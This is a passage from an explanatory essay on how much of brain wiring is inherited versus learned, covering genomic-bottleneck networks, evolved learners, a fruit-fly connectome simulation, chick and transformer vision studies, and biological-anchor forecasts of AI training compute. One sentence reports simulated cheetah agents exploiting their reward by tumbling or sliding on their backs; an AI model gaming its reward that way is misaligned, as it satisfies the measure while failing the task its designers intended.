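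Direct training has to set many more links as modules are added. Two modules of 80 neurons have 80 × 80 = 6,400 links between them, and a network that handles every n up to 40 has 38 such sets, or about 243,000 links. The genomic network hardly grows as modules are added, yet it solved equally difficult tasks. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the networks it generated also withstood random changes to their links better than directly trained networks did. The generated links were very similar from one module to the next, while directly trained links had nothing in common, so the genomic network had evidently learned a reusable rule.

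The study adds to the evidence on what a genome can encode, but it covers less than the digit experiment. Ordinary training produced the modules' internal wiring, and the output layers kept learning throughout, so the study did not test ability before practice.

### Help with new tasks

Shuvaev and colleagues found mixed evidence for Zador's suggestion that a small genome might help an animal cope with novelty. A genomic network trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothing, and the network it generated learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The researchers suspect that both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge of images.

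Colour photographs gave a better result. An uncompressed network trained on them learned to read house numbers in one pass through the training data, while a network starting from random weights took about 20. The version compressed 92-fold learned just as fast as the uncompressed one. When the researchers carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes and the uncompressed one in 4.8. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers were specific to the original categories.

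The clearest sign that compression discourages bad solutions came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forwards. Uncompressed networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back, while networks compressed 4.9-fold made it run normally. When gravity increased by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much sooner. This supports Zador's suggestion, though the compression ratio was tiny compared with a brain's.

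On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level than networks with random initial weights, but then improved along the same curve. Compression therefore did not make learning faster.

### Evolving a faster learner

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, produced the opposite combination. In each generation they let a population of networks practise a task and selected those that performed best afterwards. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before the practice, with small random changes. This removes the Lamarckian step, because nothing a parent learns passes directly to its offspring.

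One task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about five steps without practice, no better than untrained networks, which kept it up for about seven. Yet the evolved networks' choices of left or right matched those of successful networks more often than chance would predict. A second task was to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. The evolved networks couldn't do this task without practice either, but after 4,000 generations they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

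This result bears on how much data learning needs within one lifetime. It is not evidence about the genomic bottleneck, because each offspring inherits every weight. The procedure also did not save data overall. Each generation involved 100 networks practising for 100 passes, so 4,000 generations used about 40 million passes to save each later learner roughly 1,450. In evolution, this much practice can be worthwhile when very many descendants benefit.

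The journal eLife called Midler and Vazquez's investigation "useful" and the evidence "incomplete", and said the difference from earlier models remains unclear. One reviewer asked for a control in which networks alternate between brief training and random changes, without any selection. Until someone runs this control, it's hard to know how much of the speed-up is due to selection. The other reviewer thought the method largely rediscovered earlier work on meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that let a network learn quickly.

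### A fly's wiring without training

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a simulation from a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The researchers took the neurons' settings from an earlier model and tuned none of them.

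They then connected the network to a simulated body and placed it in nine arenas, where 32 odour sources lay behind walls. Twenty simulated flies with different random inputs and starting conditions explored every arena. In the rewired version, each neuron kept the same numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections but connected to different neurons.

| Version | Mean sources reached, out of 32 | Share |
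|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Rewired network | 5.80 | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for odour learning) removed | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 | 7% |

To test the role of the senses, Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from successful and unsuccessful runs and replayed them without sensory feedback from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees. The replays reached 2 per cent of the sources. Flies starting from the same position with feedback reached 94 per cent.

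The connectome contributed less to the navigation than the table might suggest. Two hand-written rules connect the network to the body, one for the senses and one for the legs. The rule for the legs calculates each turn from the difference in odour between left and right. The network contributes a single number to that calculation, from the mushroom body, which determines whether the fly turns towards the odour or away, and how strongly. In a smaller arena with three sources, Minnick and colleagues held this number fixed near its normal value. The rewired flies then reached 2.55 sources on average, and the flies without a mushroom body reached all three. The measured wiring thus gave the fly a strong tendency to approach odours, but the steering came from the hand-written rule for the legs.

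Tests outside the body avoid this difficulty. The researchers wrote down what would count as a success, then stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven pathways carried the signal, failed when rewired and met the criterion for the animal's behaviour. For example, stimulating sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and adding a bitter taste suppressed this response. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 per cent of their target's input.

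Some failures show what information a connectome lacks. In the model, the giant fibre, which triggers a fly's escape jump, could not activate its motor neuron, because in the living animal an electrical synapse that the connectome does not record also connects the two. Adding this synapse by hand restored the response. When every synapse was used as mapped, without adjustment, an odour activated 68 per cent of the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly.

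The experiment tests what wiring can do once it exists. The simulation was not trained, but the map came from an adult fly whose experience may have altered her synapses. The silenced zebrafish are therefore better evidence of innate wiring, even though the fly model covers a much larger range of circuits. A map of a newly emerged fly's brain would come closer to separating innate wiring from the effects of learning.

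### Newborn chicks and vision transformers

Animals seem to learn from far less data than machines. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested this in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* by giving animals and machines the same visual surroundings. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It has no built-in assumption that neighbouring patches belong together, and engineers usually train it on millions of images.

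The chicks had hatched in darkness and spent their first week in chambers where the only visible object was a virtual one that rotated through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the screens showed that object from new angles alongside an unfamiliar one. Chicks become attached to what they see first, so the time they spent near each object showed whether they recognised the original. They recognised it from all 11 new viewpoint ranges.

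Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a virtual animal moving around it. At ten images per second, that is a little over two hours of viewing. The transformers started with random weights and learned, without labels, to give similar internal codes to images that appeared within 300 milliseconds of each other. This tends to make a network treat successive views of an object as the same thing.

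To score the transformers, the researchers froze them and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the transformers' internal codes. All but the smallest transformer matched or beat the chicks when the classifier had seen labelled examples from 11 of the 12 ranges of view. Transformers still did about as well as the chicks when the classifier had seen examples from only one range. Convolutional networks, which have a built-in bias towards local patterns in images, did 7.3 per cent better than the transformers.

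This experiment weakens Zador's argument that young animals have too little time to learn. The chicks' week of rearing lasted about 6 × 10⁵ seconds, within the span he had in mind, and a general-purpose learner acquired the same visual ability from a small sample of what they could have seen. But the transformers only had to learn to recognise an object, whereas the chicks could also walk and had an inherited tendency to stay near the first object they saw.

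The comparison of data is also loose. The classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects, while the chicks received no labels, though a version without labels still scored above chance. Pandey and colleagues could not match the number of training examples either. They estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, which would be some three million in a week. The transformers were trained on only 80,000 different images, each used 100 times. The experiment did equalise the environment, and in that sense the transformers needed no more than the chicks.

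### Experience before birth

A chick's visual system has some organisation at hatching, while the transformers started from random weights. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) asked whether activity before birth could produce that organisation. They simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity of the developing eye, with settings based on recordings from chicks. They trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of these waves.

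The transformers developed three features of newborn visual systems. Early layers became sensitive to the orientation of edges, later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour, and units in each successive layer responded to larger areas of the image. None of these features developed when the researchers scrambled the order of the images, so the smooth movement of the waves was essential.

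Pandey and colleagues go further than their result allows when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. An inherited retinal circuit generates the waves, so in this account the genome still supplies both the training data and the tissue that learns from it. They also describe convolutional networks as having edge detectors and a similar hierarchy before any training, because engineers built these in. Direct wiring and prenatal learning can therefore produce much the same organisation, so finding it in a newborn does not show which was responsible.

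Blocking the activity in a living animal can help decide between them. The silenced zebrafish developed working motion-detecting circuits without any such waves, but edge and shape detectors in birds and mammals could still depend on activity before birth or hatching.

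## What the argument implies for AI trained from scratch and for forecasts based on evolution

The chick experiments compare a network's training with one animal's experience. Zador thought such comparisons leave out the animal's ancestors, whose successes and failures have already shaped its wiring. A network that starts from random weights has no such history.

### Supervised evolution

AI researchers use "learning" for any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in a network's connections. Biologists use it only for changes caused by an individual's experience. Zador pointed out that natural selection also extracts regularities from the world, over many generations, with the number of offspring as its reward signal. Training an artificial network has to accomplish what both evolution and individual learning do for an animal, so he thought "supervised evolution" would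 be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

On this view, a network that needs ten million labelled pictures isn't necessarily a worse learner than a child who needs far fewer, because the network has to learn from some of the pictures what the child inherited. Nobody knows how much of the child's speed comes from inheritance, so counting examples can't show which is the better learner.

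The name also fits imperfectly, because training adjusts each connection directly, while evolution can change connections only through the genome. Zador drew a similar contrast with transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and use it as the starting point for another. The new network receives most or all of the old one's connections, whereas an animal receives only what fits through the genomic bottleneck.

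### Zador's statements about AI, seven years later

In 2019 Zador judged that artificial networks could beat people at chess and Go but fell far short of a four-year-old in language, reasoning and common sense. He thought they were even further from matching simple animals. Nobody could build a machine that made a nest, stalked prey or loaded a dishwasher, and he doubted that merely scaling up existing methods would change this. He proposed the mouse as the next goal for AI. He argued that the step from mouse to human might be small because language and reason are recent additions to a brain whose basic plan is about 100 million years old.

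Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and reasoning without first matching a mouse. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November.

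Physical skill lags but is advancing. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

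Zador quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that abstract thought only seems difficult because humans took it up recently, while perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution. Moravec's view has held up better than Zador's own expectation that AI would need to reach the intelligence of a mouse before that of a human.

Zador's doubt about scaling is harder to judge, because networks grew and methods improved at the same time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. So scaling alone was not enough, but the improvements mostly didn't come from copying the wiring of brains, as Zador had hoped they would.

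Zador also argued that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. His analogy was that an aeroplane flies faster than any bird but can't dive into the water to catch a fish. The theorem-proving models count against this claim for language and reasoning, though not yet for the full range of what people do. A defender could reply that the transformer, the kind of network behind these models, is rather like the cortex, because one design can learn from text, sound or video. But if such a loose resemblance is enough, it is hard to see what result would have proved Zador wrong.

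In 2023 Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" of whether an artificial animal can deal with the physical world as well as its living counterpart. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. The robot results of 2026 measure success at set tasks, so they don't show how a machine would do on this broader test.

### Knowledge or an algorithm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, had a similar discussion about newborn zebras in the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy observed that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He concluded that evolution had built in the skill and that the zebra had not learned it through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

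Language models need some substitute for this inheritance, and Karpathy thinks pretraining provides one. He calls it "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model enough built-in knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to work. But pretraining trains models to imitate human writing and does not repeat what evolution did, so he describes the resulting models as ghosts, not animals.

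Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. He based this on the genomic bottleneck, but compact rules can also produce finished skills. The zebra's running and the oldfield mouse's escape tunnel suggest that evolution passes on some knowledge too. If Byrnes is right about the brain, Patel's description fits the cortex and Karpathy's fits the brainstem.

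Karpathy partly agreed, and replied that pretraining does two separate things. It teaches a model facts, and it develops general abilities such as in-context learning, where the model learns a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and he would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

Patel illustrated the difference with Meta's Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, so its weights have about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. When the model reads a prompt, it holds about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. These figures give some support to the comparison with evolution, since a single document leaves little trace in the weights, just as a single life leaves little trace in the genome. A prompt affects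 the model immediately, as experience affects an animal, but unlike an animal, which keeps what it learns, the model loses the prompt's contents when the session ends.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes the opposite view. In his own interview with Patel, he argued that machines should learn from the consequences of their actions, as he thinks animals do, rather than by imitating human text. Patel put Sutton's case to Karpathy, saying that animals are thrown into the world and have to make sense of it without labels. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing, because of evolution, and that much of what looks like learning is the brain maturing. The evidence from newborns supports Karpathy on the biology, but it doesn't refute Sutton's proposal, since a machine might learn from scratch even if no animal does.

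In another interview with Patel in November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever raised a problem for the view that inheritance explains why people learn from little data. Evolution may well have prepared people to see and move, but it could not have prepared them to write computer code, which they also learn from little data. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

This is good reason to think inherited skills don't account for the whole human advantage. It is weaker evidence that inheritance matters little, because the better way of learning would itself be inherited. Zador suggested that the bottleneck favours general-purpose wiring, which could help with an unfamiliar subject. People also designed programming languages to suit human minds, so a beginner may be able to reuse older abilities, such as following a sequence of steps.

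### Three biological anchors

How much evolution contributed also matters for forecasting. If training has to replace both evolution and learning within a lifetime, it might take as much computation as one human life, as all of evolution, or something in between. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used such quantities to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

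| Anchor | Biological quantity | Median training cost with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP in one brain by age 32 | 10²⁷ FLOP, later raised to 10²⁸ |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of DNA | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP in all animal brains | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Cotra gave more weight to three other anchors, which combine the speed of the human brain with the data needs of existing networks. Their medians range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

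**The lifetime anchor.** Cotra assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach its most productive age:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Zador's argument implies that this figure is too low an estimate of the computation needed to start from scratch, because it leaves out what evolution built into the newborn brain. Cotra noted that babies may inherit expectations about faces, language, the edges of objects and basic physics, and that a machine might need extra computation to catch up. This was one of four reasons she gave for multiplying the anchor by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. The later increase to 10²⁸ had an economic reason, which was that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built such a system already.

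**The genome anchor.** Here Cotra used the number of bytes in the genome as the number of adjustable parameters in a model. Her general formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the FLOP the model uses per second, H is the length in seconds of one training example, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants fitted to existing networks. The last part, K × P^α, gives the number of examples. She set F at 10¹⁶ and let H range from one year to 32, roughly the time over which evolution tests a human life. The median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP then implies nearly two billion examples, each lasting years.

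Zador's calculation does not by itself support this anchor. Evolution did search among small genomes and not among complete wiring diagrams, but the size of a set of instructions does not show how much searching it takes to find that set. A short password, for example, can take a long time to guess. In the genomic-bottleneck experiments, too, producing the small network took many rounds of training.

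Genome size is a doubtful measure of parameter count. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same length, so the genome anchor gives both the same number of parameters. It would give a lungfish far more. Cotra was sceptical that researchers could soon design a model that does so much computation with so few parameters. She also calculated that, if the anchor were right, training a system with as many parameters as the anchor gives a mouse to pick up new video games would cost about $2.25 million, yet nobody had built such a system by 2020.

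**The evolution anchor.** Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took the typical animal over that time to be something like a nematode worm, with 10²¹ alive at once and each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second:

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This figure includes the work that produced inherited wiring, which the lifetime anchor omits. But it counts the whole search, including every worm that left no descendants or was outside the lineage that led to humans. Each life also provides very little information for natural selection, whereas gradient-based training gets a correction for every token. Cotra agreed that engineers could improve on evolution with smaller populations and clearer signals, but she did not change the estimate, partly because she might have missed other computation, such as simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons.

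### Luck in the evolutionary record

Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, defended the anchors in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the anchors are bounds, the evolution anchor is the natural upper bound, because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined that kind of reasoning in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that 10⁴¹ FLOP of evolution is usually enough. If only one comparable planet in a million produces intelligence, a search that worked the same way would need about 10⁴⁷ FLOP on average.

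Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence less distorted by this selection effect, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses are both good at solving problems, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, so this ability probably didn't take extraordinary luck to evolve. The later steps to language and science happened only in humans, so we lack similar evidence about how much luck they took.

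### Objections to the yardstick itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the method in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that a figure for one is a poor guide to the other, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. When pressed for a biological comparison, he placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood, according to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander. This matches Zador's account of training as a mixture of the two, but it is hardly usable as a forecast because the estimates for childhood and evolution, 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹, are 17 orders of magnitude apart.

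Byrnes objects to the role the comparison gives evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he considers the idea that engineers will run an automated search that designs an intelligent system more or less by itself, as evolution designed the brain. He thinks people will probably design the learning algorithm themselves instead. In the analogy he prefers, the genome corresponds to the program code, a lifetime of learning to training, and evolution to the engineers.

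His main reason is that automated search works best for programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a large cluster and rest on fairly simple principles. If he is right, most of the evolution anchor corresponds to research rather than training, and the lifetime anchor is the better comparison for a training run.

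Large language models fit neither analogy neatly. People designed the transformer and its training procedure, as Byrnes would expect, but an automated search produced the in-context learning that Karpathy described. Byrnes accepted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had learned to learn in a limited sense. He doubted this would be enough for general intelligence, because people keep revising what they know as they think, while GPT-3's weights stay fixed. Language models have recently proved open conjectures, which suggests that they can build more new understanding than he expected, although they still don't retain it as people do.

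### The cost of training in 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Kaplan's article, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

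A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 100 times Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime and a million-billionth of her estimate for evolution. Her medians assume the algorithms of 2020, so a comparison with them has to adjust for progress since then. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts that progress at about threefold a year, or roughly 730-fold over six years. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is somewhat above the lifetime anchor's final median and far below those of all the other anchors.

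This vindicates the lifetime anchor only if current models are transformative. Cotra associated "transformative" with the world economy growing by about 30 per cent a year, and growth has come nowhere near that. But the comparison does show that models can do research-level mathematics with far less computation than evolution used.

Cotra's central forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, which Alexander now considers about twenty years too late. He blames her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was only about 30 per cent a year and based mostly on a study of image classifiers. A 2025 review by John Crox replaced the assumptions in a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, with measured trends, which moved the forecast to 2030.

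Alexander also found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that must plan over hours or days, barely changes the forecast, because the lifetime and evolution anchors roughly cancel out. He sees this as either the method working as intended or good luck. The forecast is a poor test of whether evolution is a useful yardstick, because the evolution anchor had so little effect on it. Yudkowsky was right that the forecast's date was too late, but Alexander thinks the wholly new methods Yudkowsky expected have yet to appear. Alexander doesn't count the models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in 2024, as a change on that scale.

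### Text as a second inheritance

Models may be able to manage without evolution's computation partly because they learn from its products. People with evolved brains wrote the training text after years of learning from other people. By learning to predict this text, a model can pick up which distinctions people find useful and how they reason, without a genome and without repeating the evolution of the brain.

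A large language model can also store far more information than a genome. If each of Llama 3's 70 billion parameters takes 16 bits, the model has room for about 1.1 × 10¹² bits, nearly 200 times the capacity of human DNA. Training a model that large takes a lot of text. Cotra calculated that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. At the same speed, the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3 would take about 5,000 lifetimes.

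The training figures leave out the computation people's brains performed to produce the text. Cotra put a good typing speed at slightly over one word per second. Fifteen trillion tokens are roughly 10¹³ words, so typing them would take about 10¹³ seconds. In that time the writers' brains would perform some 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the computation in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and this ignores everything the writers had to learn first. The estimate is very rough, since much text on the internet is copied, but it suggests that a training run takes relatively little computation partly because people have already done much of the thinking that went into the text.

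Text should help AI least with the skills that evolution built in most thoroughly. People can write out a proof, but they can't describe how they keep their balance, because they have no access to the circuits that do it. This would explain why AI reached research mathematics before it reached the physical skill of a mouse. But a shortage of robot data and the difficulty of building good hands could also explain the gap. And the language models that controlled a simulated humanoid did well enough to suggest that some of what they learn from text carries over to controlling a body.
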